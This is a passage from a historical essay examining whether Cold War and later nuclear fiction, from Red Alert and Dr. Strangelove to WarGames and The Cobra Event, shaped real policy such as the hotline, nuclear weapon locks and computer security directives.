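Suppose a leader thinks there is a probability *p* that an attack is on its way. Striking first means certain war, with losses *S*. Waiting means larger losses *R*, but only if the attack is real, so the expected loss is *p* × *R*. A leader who cares only about those losses will strike first if *p* is greater than *S*/*R*. As an invented example, suppose a first strike can destroy most of the other side's missiles on the ground. Striking first then leads to 50 million deaths, and waiting leads to 100 million if the attack is real. The threshold is 50%, so a leader who is 60% sure will attack. If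 both sides' missiles would survive a first strike, striking first might only reduce the deaths from 100 million to 95 million. That raises the threshold to 95%, and the same leader will wait for better evidence.

Each side's estimates also affect the other's. If American missiles are safe from attack, the Soviets know that the Americans have less reason to rush, so an ambiguous signal from America frightens them less. For the same reason, Schelling warned that some threats backfire. A stronger American ability to strike first makes the Soviets more afraid of waiting, which is especially dangerous during a false alarm.

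This led Schelling to conclusions that many people who feared accidental war would have disliked. Keeping bombers constantly in the air might cause more crashes but still make war less likely, because airborne bombers are safe from surprise attack and nobody has to hurry to use them. Disarmament could be dangerous if it left a country with so few weapons that it felt it had to use them at once. Better radar was less useful than it seemed, because if a force depends on fifteen minutes' warning, somebody has to decide within fifteen minutes whether the warning is real. Schelling preferred to spend the money on missiles in hardened silos or on submarines, which would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory".

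Very little of this is in *Red Alert*, and Schelling had already worked out much of it. In April 1958 he had written *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* for RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He may have added the novels to the article as an afterthought. He told Lindley in 2000 that he had mentioned *Red Alert* to a magazine editor while discussing an article on accidental war, and that the editor had suggested opening with a review of the fiction.

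Schelling's main remedy, forces such as submarines that are safe enough to wait, would not have stopped Quinten either, because he isn't reacting to a false alarm. A lock that he couldn't open would have stopped him. Forces that can wait matter in the second half of the plot, when the Soviet premier has to decide whether to believe the president. The article is also closest to the novel on this part of the plot. Schelling proposed that each side should be able to tell the other quickly that an accident was an accident, and to ask it "to sit still until the dust settles". He also worried about how two countries on full alert would stand down, since neither would want to relax first, and recommended "facilities for quick negotiation" to arrange it.

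The novel's influence on the article therefore seems modest, but it is unusually well documented. Schelling named the novel in print within about two years of reading it and explained what he admired. It gave him a detailed example and probably sharpened his interest in bargaining at the brink, but the theory was his own.

### An afternoon with Kubrick

The article helped the novel more than the reverse. Schelling told Lindley that someone had handed him the book on a flight in 1958 and that he liked it enough to buy and give away about four dozen copies. The magazine whose editor had suggested the book review rejected the article, but the *Bulletin* published it. A friend at the London *Observer* then had it reprinted there, and the film director Stanley Kubrick read it and contacted George.

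Kubrick and George then met Schelling to discuss a film. Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* quotes a later account in which two other nuclear strategists, Morton Halperin and William Kaufmann, joined them for an afternoon and evening. Their problem was that the plot was out of date. George had written about bombers, which take hours to arrive and can turn back, but by then both countries were moving to long-range missiles, which arrive in about half an hour and which nobody can call back.

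Schelling, Kubrick and George tried to work out a plot in which missiles started the war, but failed. "We had a hell of a time getting that damn war started," Schelling recalled. Only bombers left enough time for the war room scenes, including one where the president must decide whether to send the rest of the force after them. They also concluded that the war couldn't start without somebody crazy in the Air Force, at which point Kubrick and George decided to make what they called a nightmare comedy. Schelling had hoped for a serious film. He thought *Dr. Strangelove* got the point across but partly lost *Red Alert*'s theme of how hard it is to start a nuclear war.

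Their trouble with the plot offers little comfort, because they were looking for a war that lasts long enough to fill a film. A false alarm that gives a president ten minutes to decide makes poor drama, but it was the danger that worried Schelling most in his article, and missiles made it worse. The session did test the scenario against new technology and showed that everything that saves the world in *Red Alert* depends on the bombers being slow.

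### Did the novel produce the hotline?

The practical result that people most often link to *Red Alert* is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in August 1963. 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*, a local newspaper column, repeats the usual version, in which Schelling credited the novel with making the superpowers more aware of the benefits of direct communication. The column also wrongly describes the line's first use as a call between Kennedy and Khrushchev. The line carried text, and the first message was a test sentence about a quick brown fox.

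Schelling was clearly exposed to the novel, and he also helped create the hotline. According to *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher 1990), a study for the US Army War College, he approached Henry Owen, a policy planner at the State Department, in 1961 with a proposal for a direct link. Owen persuaded his director, Gerard Smith, who became a strong advocate. No similar evidence connects the novel to Owen, Smith, Kennedy or Khrushchev. Some of Schelling's four dozen copies may have reached influential people, but Lindley doesn't say who got them.

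Sources from the time support giving the novel less credit than later accounts do. Schelling's 1960 article praises the bargaining scenes and calls for quick communication, but he didn't present that call as a lesson from the scenes. When he discussed exchanging information to prevent misunderstandings, he cited a speech that Secretary of State Christian Herter had given that February. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* (1966), reprinted in Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026), he traced the idea's origins past Herter and the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko to Xenophon. In Xenophon's account, a Greek general asks to meet his Persian counterpart because their armies are so wary of each other that one may attack out of fear. The Persians use the meeting to kill the Greek leaders, which Schelling admitted was not a creditable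 start for arms control.

The match is also loose. The leaders in *Red Alert* talk directly, and a reader might well have noticed that their real counterparts had no direct line, but people could have seen the need for enemies to talk in an emergency without reading the book.

The idea of a hotline had plenty of other sources. Miller (2020) notes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that someone had proposed it without success in 1958. On 20 March 1960, six months before Schelling's article, Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, published an open letter asking Eisenhower and Khrushchev to set up a telephone line to prevent an accidental war, open day and night with interpreters standing by. Thousands of readers wrote in to support him, and he lobbied Kennedy, Nixon and Khrushchev, who all publicly endorsed the idea. Gorkin may have read *Red Alert*, but there is no evidence that he did. Schelling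 told Lindley that a *Parade* cover helped start the myth that the hotline was a telephone.

Despite this support, the two governments did not set up a link. Thacher describes State Department officials who didn't want the president talking to the Soviets without their knowledge, and a chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who warned of Russian tricks. The United States formally proposed one in April 1962, but the talks stalled because the Soviets would discuss it only as part of general disarmament.

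The Cuban missile crisis followed in October, when the two governments came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Time reported the following spring that some messages between the Kremlin and the White House took as long as seven hours. The Soviets ended up announcing on public radio that they would withdraw the missiles. On 12 December the United States submitted a new paper on the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The Soviets accepted the proposal in April 1963, and the two sides signed the hotline agreement on 20 June. They chose teleprinters, partly because Kennedy feared that a few heated words over a telephone might lead to war.

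The Cuban missile crisis is enough to explain the timing of the hotline. If *Red Alert* contributed, it was one of several influences on one of several people who already had the idea before the crisis. Even that contribution would have some value, since Schelling had predicted in 1960 that arms control might suddenly become urgent after a scare, and that it would then matter whether anyone had prepared the ideas. The two governments agreed within eight months of the crisis on a measure that had made no progress for four years. But this is a rather discouraging example of rehearsal, because they went through the crisis without the line that people had been requesting since 1958.

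It is also unclear how much the line improved safety. Miller describes how Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged messages over it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. At one point Kosygin used it to threaten military action, and Johnson responded by moving a fleet towards Syria.

### Novels and crisis games

Governments also used games to think through crises in advance. In GBH's *Interview with Thomas Schelling, 1986* (1986), Schelling described games he helped run for American and sometimes allied officials in the early 1960s. Military and civilian players split into red and blue teams and received a story that led up to a drastic decision. The story typically involved an uprising in East Germany that put Berlin at risk. A control team fed the players misleading information to push them to act aggressively.

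Schelling had expected the games to escalate easily to the brink of nuclear war, but they rarely did. The first one he took part in was meant to study what would happen at SAC headquarters, and in game after game almost nothing happened there. He told GBH that senior officials were too cautious to act recklessly even in a game, and that they expected the Soviets to be cautious too. He hoped this meant that real escalation is hard to start.

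The war games tested only the sort of people who were invited. Quinten would have been a poor choice for a game meant to show how officials normally behave, and if invited, he would presumably have kept his plan to himself. George could put him in command of a base and follow the consequences, which made the novel a better tool for finding out what one determined person could do to a system.

The games were better at finding problems that come from people disagreeing. In one of them, American, British, French and German players tested a new procedure that fixed in advance what the allies would do at each of three stages of a crisis. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that it had mainly changed the argument from what to do next to which stage they were in. A novelist might have thought of that, but the players discovered it by having the argument. Schelling also learned from the games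 that speed often mattered more than size, since a platoon that arrived within a day could do the work of a much larger force that came later.

As the novelist, George decided both what the president would offer and how the premier would respond. The Atlantic City bargain could therefore show Schelling that such a negotiation was worth studying, but not whether it would work. In a war game, the blue team could have offered Atlantic City, but another team would have decided how to respond.

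## Fail-Safe, Dr. Strangelove and the control of nuclear weapons

*Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*, a rival story in which a mechanical fault sends the bombers, both reached far more people than Schelling's article did. The US Air Force made an effort to answer them both. Many people also credit them with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Air Force's response shows that it noticed the stories, but not that they changed anything else. The locks are a good test of whether they did, because officials left dated documents at most of the important steps.

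### A broken machine and a mad general

Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler published the novel *Fail-Safe* in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and it became a best-seller. In the novel, an equipment fault during an alert sends a group of American bombers an order to attack Moscow. Their crews have learned to ignore anyone who tries to talk them out of it. The president helps the Soviets shoot the bombers down, but one gets through. To convince the Soviets that the attack was an accident, he has an American bomber destroy New York. This is so close to the Atlantic City bargain in *Red Alert* that it led to a plagiarism lawsuit. A film guide from the University of North Carolina (2019) calls Sidney Lumet's 1964 adaptation one of the first Hollywood films to seriously propose that a system error could cause nuclear war.

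*Dr. Strangelove* opened in January 1964. General Jack D. Ripper, who believes that fluoridated water is a communist plot, orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union under Plan R, the emergency retaliation plan from *Red Alert*. A device on each aircraft, the CRM-114, blocks any message without the right code. Lindley points out that Plan R and the CRM-114, which stops an enemy from faking a recall, each look sensible on their own. Together they make Ripper's order almost impossible to reverse. One aircraft reaches a target and sets off a Soviet doomsday machine.

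### The Air Force makes its own film

The Air Force refused to help Kubrick make *Dr. Strangelove* because it found the idea of a general starting a nuclear war implausible, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a group that works on nuclear policy. That film and *Fail-Safe* both carry a notice stating the Air Force's view that its safeguards would prevent the events depicted.

The philosopher Sidney Hook had already attacked the novel in a 1963 pamphlet, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy*. Hook argued that Burdick and Wheeler had greatly exaggerated the chance of a mechanical failure, and that Soviet ambitions were the more serious danger. The real system partly supports his first point. Under what SAC called positive control, bombers flew to a holding point and turned back unless they received a "go" message, so they would return home if their radios failed. The novel's plot depends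 on a much stranger fault that produces a valid order by mistake.

The Air Force also made a documentary, *SAC Command Post*, which *The Air Force versus Hollywood* (Burr, 2010) first made public. It shows SAC's underground headquarters in Nebraska, including the gold telephone that would relay the president's orders. In the film, crews have to authenticate an order and act together before they can drop a bomb or launch a missile, so nobody can start a war by "unauthorized launch".

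Burr thinks the novels and films probably prompted the documentary, but he found very little about how the Air Force came to make it. He dates it by a newspaper an officer reads on screen, apparently from June 1963. By then the novel *Fail-Safe* had been out for eight months, and the *New York Times* had quoted Kubrick that April on his forthcoming film about a "psychotic general". Neither film had opened, so the Air Force would have been responding to a best-seller and some advance publicity. The documentary's emphasis on unauthorised launch fits that explanation, but the Air Force made publicity films all the time and might have made one about its headquarters anyway.

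There is no evidence that the documentary was ever shown. Burr suggests that President Johnson's officials wanted calmer relations with Moscow and had no use for a film promising that SAC would "prevail if we have to fight". If he is right about the film's origins, it is the best-documented effect of the two stories on the Air Force.

### What the public couldn't check

Experts outside the Air Force were just as dismissive. *Picturing Armageddon*, a Common Dreams opinion piece on official reactions to nuclear films, repeats two of their judgments from the *New Yorker*. A specialist at the Institute for Strategic Studies called the plot of *Dr. Strangelove* "impossible on a dozen counts". A former deputy secretary of defense said that nothing could be "further from the truth" than the idea that anyone could authorise the use of a nuclear weapon without the president's approval.

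He was wrong, or at best misleading. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that President Eisenhower approved instructions in late 1959 that gave top commanders, including the commander of SAC, advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. The SAC commander could respond if, for example, Soviet missiles were on their way to the United States and nobody could reach the president. The government still withholds part of the wording. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* describes a confirmed nuclear attack in which the commander can't contact the Joint Chiefs, but censors have removed the text on what he may do next.

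In 1964 filmgoers had no way to find this out. The National Security Archive asked for another set of the documents in 1993 and got them in April 2001, 37 years after *Dr. Strangelove* opened. *SAC Command Post* doesn't mention advance authority.

The film was still wrong about who had this authority. Eisenhower's instructions gave it to a few senior commanders after an attack, while Plan R gives it to the commander of a single base. A real Ripper would have had no authority to send his bombers, but he might have been able to do it. Burr lists bomber crews' ability to act on their own among the problems the Air Force documentary passed over. The journalist Eric Schlosser called his 2014 *New Yorker* article *Almost Everything in "Dr. Strangelove" Was True*, and concluded that American officers could have started a nuclear war by themselves. The exceptions include the doomsday machine, which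 Lindley considers unrealistic, and Ripper's legal position, to which the Air Force fairly objected.

Schlosser's wider history of nuclear accidents, *Command and Control*, persuaded Bruce Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer, that the risks were far greater than officials had admitted. Blair adds that even presidents and defence secretaries often didn't know how many dangers there were, so some of the officials who denied the films' premises may have believed what they were saying. The London Review of Books piece *Command and Control* gives the sceptics' reply that people have always exaggerated the danger and no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. That record suggests accidental detonations are rare, but it doesn't make the denials of 1964 true.

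Some of SAC's real generals were also alarming. Lindley recounts that Curtis LeMay, who ran SAC for most of the 1950s, said he would destroy the Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. When a government adviser objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his policy. Thomas Power commanded SAC when *Dr. Strangelove* was in production, and a general who had served under him later admitted to worrying that Power "was not stable". The Federation of American Scientists also cites Douglas MacArthur, who in 1950 requested authorization to use atomic bombs against 26 targets in China, but he is a weaker example because he sought permission.

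*Dr. Strangelove* was impressively accurate, whether through prediction or guesswork about secrets, but that doesn't show it influenced policy. After both films had come out, the Air Force kept flying armed bombers around the clock, the practice that makes Ripper's attack possible. According to Burr, those flights ended after B-52s carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, leaving radioactive debris in two friendly countries.

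### Where the coded locks came from

The idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons is older than *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*. Fred Iklé proposed them to the Air Force's advisers at RAND in October 1958, in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. *Red Alert* came out that same year, but a study of this kind takes months, so Iklé would have had to read the novel very soon after it was published for it to influence his proposal.

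The political pressure came from Congress and had little to do with American generals. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the weapons programme, was worried about the bombs that the United States had placed with its allies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). Committee members visited 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. In Germany they found an aircraft ready for take-off, carrying live nuclear weapons, with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly started to leave, the sentry said he would shoot him, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

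Kennedy read the committee's report after taking office in 1961 and stopped sending more nuclear weapons to the allies, while engineers at the Sandia laboratory began working on locks. The Joint Chiefs resisted, arguing that no single device could make the weapons both safer and more ready for use. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* records that by July a Pentagon research official named Marvin Stern was recommending a mechanical lock against unauthorised use. He thought an electronic one was still years away.

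The decision itself is in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). In a memo of 29 May, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things that a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

- stop "an individual psychotic"
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- prevent American or allied forces from using the weapons without authorisation in a crisis or a battle
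- keep the weapons useless to a group or a foreign government that had seized them

Wiesner thought existing precautions had already solved part of the first problem, and that the new locks would probably solve the rest. On 6 June Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, which covered every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use it. Wiesner estimated this would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

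*Fail-Safe* came out four months after Kennedy's order and *Dr. Strangelove* nineteen months after it, so neither can explain where the locks came from. *Red Alert* came out early enough that it could have influenced the order, and the psychotic Wiesner described resembles the novel's general. But anyone who has to guard thousands of nuclear weapons would think of a madman getting hold of one without having read the novel, and the trip to Germany had given the government a more pressing reason to act.

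The order in which weapons got their locks is also evidence against the idea that the films led to them. Both stories are about SAC's bombers, so if they had prompted the locks, SAC's weapons should have been the first to get them, but they were close to last. Steven Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks, says they were originally introduced because of America's allies. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, SAC's new long-range missile, until it had a feasibility report. SAC's bombers and missiles did not get coded controls until the 1970s. Even then, a 1973 manual required Minuteman crews to keep the eight code switches set to 00000000 under normal conditions. The Air Force denies that this was ever the launch code.

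A lock would not necessarily have helped in either story. Wiesner noted that officers at any level could hold the combination. If a distant headquarters held it, Ripper's crews could not have armed their bombs. But Plan R is meant for use after headquarters is destroyed, so a government that wanted to keep the plan would have had to give Ripper the combination as well. In *Fail-Safe*, the problem is a false order. Wiesner expected headquarters to be able to send the combination by the same means as a "go" code, so a fault that sent the code by mistake might also send the combination. Some people credit *Fail-Safe* with the locks, but the locks address the problem in *Dr. Strangelove*, where a commander orders an attack without authority.

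*Fail-Safe* could still have had some influence after June 1962. In March 1963, five months after the novel appeared, the government gave the lock programme the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). Public alarm about the novel may have contributed, but the missile crisis is a far more obvious cause, and the programme was still about weapons in NATO.

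The films might have had more to do with SAC's locks in the 1970s, since by then a generation of officials could have seen them. John Isaacs of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers *Dr. Strangelove* one of the two most influential films ever made about nuclear danger, because it got Americans to think about the size of the arsenals. Isaacs is describing the film's effect on public attention, so connecting it to the locks would require evidence that an official in the early 1970s had it in mind, and an explanation of why it took so long to work. Officials at the time were worried about insiders misusing weapons, as Ripper does in the film, but they could have had that worry without seeing it. Even in Europe, where Kennedy had ordered locks for all the weapons, many still had none when Greece and Turkey clashed over Cyprus in 1974. Since the Pentagon was slow to carry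 out even a president's order, it seems unlikely that a comedy made it act faster.

### The same reply to other films

Officials had used a similar defence against *On the Beach* in 1959. Two weeks before the film opened around the world, the US Information Agency, which handled American publicity abroad, issued an "Infoguide" that called the film "highly fictionalized" and scientifically inaccurate. In the film, the last survivors are in the Southern Hemisphere, waiting to die of fallout. Common Dreams quotes the Infoguide as saying that if people there needed any protection at all, "an ordinary basement would suffice".

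The agency was partly right that an ordinary nuclear war would probably not have killed everyone in Melbourne. Radiation from fallout drops roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth of its level at one hour. But the Infoguide also claimed that fallout would affect only the countries under attack and their neighbours, which would not have reassured people living there. After the premiere, the agency noted in a second Infoguide, apparently with relief, that most critics were treating the film as pure drama.

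Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) got much the same treatment. In the film, a single missile of unknown origin is heading for Chicago, and two American interceptors fail to stop it. A week before the film reached Netflix, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency produced a memo that called the plot fictional and meant for entertainment, and said that the real interceptors had a 100% success rate, compared with 61% in the film. New Lines Magazine's *Nuclear War Movies Are Back* reports that the film's writers respectfully disagreed, citing their own conversations with nuclear experts.

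This time outsiders could check the figures. Kimball (2025), in *Film Perspective*, counted 12 hits in 21 tests since 1999, or 57%, so the film slightly overstated the Pentagon's success rate. The memo reported 100% because it covered only tests from roughly the past decade. Leaving out older tests is somewhat reasonable, since engineers may have fixed the earlier faults, but 21 tests in 26 years leave few for the last ten. Kimball also calls the tests highly scripted.

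The film's failed interception is unlikely even by its own figure. If each interceptor has a 61% chance of hitting and the two succeed or fail independently, both will miss about 15% of the time (0.39 × 0.39), or about 18% with Kimball's 57%. Bigelow filmed the unlucky case, which is reasonable for a film about risk. Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association and admires the film, accepts that an attack with a single missile is also unlikely. He thinks a real attack would more probably grow out of a regional war and involve dozens or hundreds of missiles, which would be harder to stop.

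Kimball hoped that the film would lead the public to demand action, and cited a survey commissioned by NTI. A thousand Americans watched the two-minute trailer and another thousand watched something unrelated. Of those who saw the trailer, 44.9% said that nuclear weapons keep us safe, and 74.3% wanted the United States to work on reducing them worldwide. Kimball reports that the first figure was lower than in the other group and the second was higher, but he doesn't say by how much, so readers can't tell how much the trailer changed opinions. He adds that people who see the whole film "will surely feel even more strongly". Nobody had tested that, and some viewers disliked the film because it ends before the president decides what to do.

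Neither Kimball nor Common Dreams names any policy that changed because of *A House of Dynamite*, and none had come to light by late 2026. This is weak evidence that the film had no influence, since a year is a short time in nuclear policy. But the government was not moving in the direction the film favoured. President Trump already wanted to spend at least $175 billion more on missile defence, and New Lines Magazine reports that he announced a return to nuclear testing around the time the film came out.

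## Two presidents who asked whether a story could come true

The Air Force responded to *Dr. Strangelove* by assuring the public that its plot could not happen. Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton each finished a thriller and asked officials whether the events in it were really possible. Each got a worrying reply, and new policy followed within about fifteen months.

Sometimes a story leads someone in power to order an inquiry, and the findings then drive policy. This leaves better evidence than a change of feeling does. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, Reagan wrote that *The Day After* "left me greatly depressed". That is good evidence of his mood, but a mood can affect many later decisions or none. When a president asks a question, someone has to answer it, often in writing. A historian can look for the question, the answer and the orders that followed, and check whether each led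 to the next. The inquiry also gives the government a chance to find out if the story is nonsense.

The drawback of consulting experts is that the story's influence becomes harder to measure. Once experts have confirmed a danger, officials can act on their word rather than on the film. Usually the most we can credit to the story is that someone powerful asked the question sooner.

### Reagan and WarGames

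*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983. Its hero, a teenager named David Lightman, has his computer dial one telephone number after another, looking for a games company. He reaches a computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War, which nearly causes a real nuclear war.

Reagan certainly saw *WarGames*. The White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), the official log of his movements, lists a screening at Camp David on Saturday 4 June. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's two writers, had arranged it. His parents used to invite the Reagans to their dinner parties. He told MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Californian freeway, signalled that he would call her, and rang her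 office the next day.

The usual account of what followed comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan's *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). The next Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviets. He put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and described the plot in detail while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

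The account depends on that exchange, which is less well documented than the screening. Kaplan writes that he drew on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library, but he doesn't specify which of them support the exchange with Vessey. An earlier version by the *Washington Post* reporter Lou Cannon, which Wired's *WarGames* (2008) retells, includes no question to Vessey. In that version, Reagan interrupts a discussion of the MX missile to describe the film, and a lawmaker begs him not to give away the ending. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for Wednesday 8 June covers his meeting with congressional leaders but doesn't mention the film. The day is also a little uncertain, because the log lists two other arms-control meetings with members of Congress on the Tuesday.

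None of this contradicts Kaplan. Lawmakers who talked to a reporter would have remembered the president acting out a teen thriller better than an aside to a general. Reagan also noted that the Joint Chiefs attended a Rose Garden ceremony straight after Wednesday's meeting, so Vessey was probably at the White House that morning. And the question was easy to think of. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan broke the silence at the end by asking, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor replied that it could and that he had done it himself, referring to Lightman's trick of working a payphone with the ring top from a drinks can.

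### Why the general could answer in a week

According to Kaplan, Vessey gave the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham had worked at the NSA and knew that it had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems. He assumed that other countries could one day do the same to American systems.

Latham was also an old friend of Willis Ware, who ran the computer science department at RAND. In April 1967 Ware had written a paper warning that if many people could use a computer from a distance, anyone with the right skills could get in from an unprotected location and go through both secret and unclassified files. The warning had little effect. Thirteen years later Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, asked Ware whether the military would leave such a machine open to the telephone network. Ware,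 who had helped design the software for NORAD's computer, told them that the computer was supposed to be closed, but that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a port open.

The inquiry was therefore less independent of the film than it looks, since Ware had advised the screenwriters and was close to the official who checked their premise. Latham did have separate grounds for his answer, because he knew what the NSA was doing to other countries. But the film contained nothing that the government's own specialists didn't know. It brought a sixteen-year-old warning directly to a president who had the authority to make people respond. That is a real contribution if the specialists could not have reached him otherwise, but few screenwriters have the connections to arrange a screening through the First Lady's office.

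### Directive 145

On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It ordered the government to secure any system that handled classified information, and to protect systems with other sensitive material in proportion to the threat. It created a steering group and a committee to set policy, and made the director of the NSA the "national manager" for the security of telecommunications and computers. Its opening paragraph warned that foreign nations were already exploiting such systems extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could too.

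Kaplan writes that Reagan's question prompted the memos and studies that led to this directive. Papers from the time complicate this account. An early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA cover note dated 7 September. According to the note, Ken deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a November 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, about twelve weeks after the screening, and the NSA supplied a draft.

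The timing fits Kaplan's account, but a telecommunications policy nearly six years old might have been due for revision anyway. The draft added computers, which the CIA official thought changed the policy's scope significantly. This is a fair match with the film, since Reagan had asked about computers. The final directive is a slightly closer match because it told officials to start with computers connected to telecommunications lines, the weakness Lightman exploits. But anyone extending a telecommunications policy to computers would probably have started there.

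What happened over the winter is evidence against the film's influence on the directive. Internal notes from the CIA (1983), which continue into February 1984, show that the agency's deputy director got computer security removed from the draft, leaving only communications. The NSA then wrote a new version, which one CIA official said contained "all the things we were against in the earlier version." The notes mention neither the film nor any question from the president. If officials had seen the directive as their answer to Reagan, the CIA could hardly have removed the subject he had asked about. The NSA had its own reason to put computers back, since the directive would give it authority over them.

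*WarGames* probably did bring computer security to Reagan's attention, and may well have encouraged the officials who wanted a new policy. But the directive itself also came about because an agency wanted the job. A memo from that summer telling deGraffenreid's group to follow up Vessey's answer would nearly prove that the film led to the directive, but Kaplan's article doesn't cite one.

The NSA's new role soon caused trouble. The directive tells the government to encourage and advise private companies, and to assist them where appropriate, and it gives the NSA no right to examine another department's facilities without permission. That is milder than Kaplan's description of it as putting the agency in charge of every computer in the country, including private ones. It still reached well beyond military secrets. In June 1985 Congress's auditors at the GAO testified about its effects on agencies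 not normally thought of as part of national security, in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). The auditors called the directive a positive step, largely in line with what a House subcommittee had recommended in a report on computer security. In October 1986 the steering group extended the scheme with a *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986).

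Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman and civil libertarian, objected to giving a spy agency this role at home, and got Congress to pass a law that overrode Reagan's directive. In July 1990 the first President Bush signed a revised version, *National Security Directive 42*. Reagan's arrangement had lasted less than six years. According to NIETP's *National Authority*, a government training programme's guide to the rules, the NSA's director remained national manager, now for national security systems. The original directive's committee, the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee, did exist and had its own governing procedures, although MEL Magazine reports that privacy concerns stopped it from ever forming.

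### The film in Congress and in court

Congress used *WarGames* more openly. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that members introduced several bills against hacking in 1984, showed clips from the film in committee hearings, and described it as a realistic picture of the threat. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* also reports that clips were shown. The bills produced the first federal laws against hacking, which led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, still the main American law on the subject.

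The *WarGames* clips shown in hearings are very clear evidence that lawmakers had the film in mind. They also meet Valerie Hudson's condition that most people in the discussion know the story. The clips helped to explain the problem, which may have made the laws easier to pass. But committees tend to choose exhibits that support a bill they already favour, so Congress might have acted on hacking without the film.

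The film also spread a mistaken belief. John Draper, an early telephone hacker who advised the production, thought finding a computer by scanning telephone numbers was realistic but called the film's missile-command computer "silly". Vessey likewise confirmed that outsiders could get into military computers, but that did not mean they could start a war by telephone. Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who spent five years in prison, told Wired that a judge had him held in solitary confinement for nearly a year after a prosecutor claimed that he could dial NORAD and launch a nuclear missile. Mitnick said he had never hacked into NORAD, and blamed *WarGames* for making people believe it. If he was right, the court accepted the least plausible part of the film, which nobody had checked.

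### Clinton and The Cobra Event

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, published on 21 October 1997, a scientist turned terrorist releases an engineered virus in New York. The victims seem to have a cold, then begin to bite off their own fingers. Crowley writes in *Political booknotes*, a review of the biological weapons history *Germs*, that a molecular biologist at a 1997 retreat urged President Clinton to read the novel. It frightened him. Liptak, in *Pathogen induced collapse*, quotes *Germs* on what Clinton did next. He asked friends, cabinet members and even Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, whether they had read it. After a meeting on another subject, he took John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, into the Oval Office and asked whether the plot was plausible. Crowley reports that the answer "was not reassuring."

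On 10 April 1998, less than six months after the novel appeared, Clinton met outside scientists. A captioned photograph, the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998), shows him with the geneticists Joshua Lederberg and Craig Venter. Hamre and Donna Shalala, the health secretary, also attended. Time quotes the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, who wrote that Clinton held the meeting "as a result of" reading the novel, and was so impressed that he asked the experts to brief senior officials at the defence and health departments.

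In May the *Washington Post* pointed out that the government had a stock of antibiotics for troops but none for civilians. Some officials were surprised at how fast the White House moved to change that. On 21 October, exactly a year after the novel's publication, Clinton signed a budget with about $51 million for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to stockpile drugs and vaccines. That stockpile became the Strategic National Stockpile. A former head of the agency that oversees it told *Time* that the novel had helped guide Clinton's thinking.

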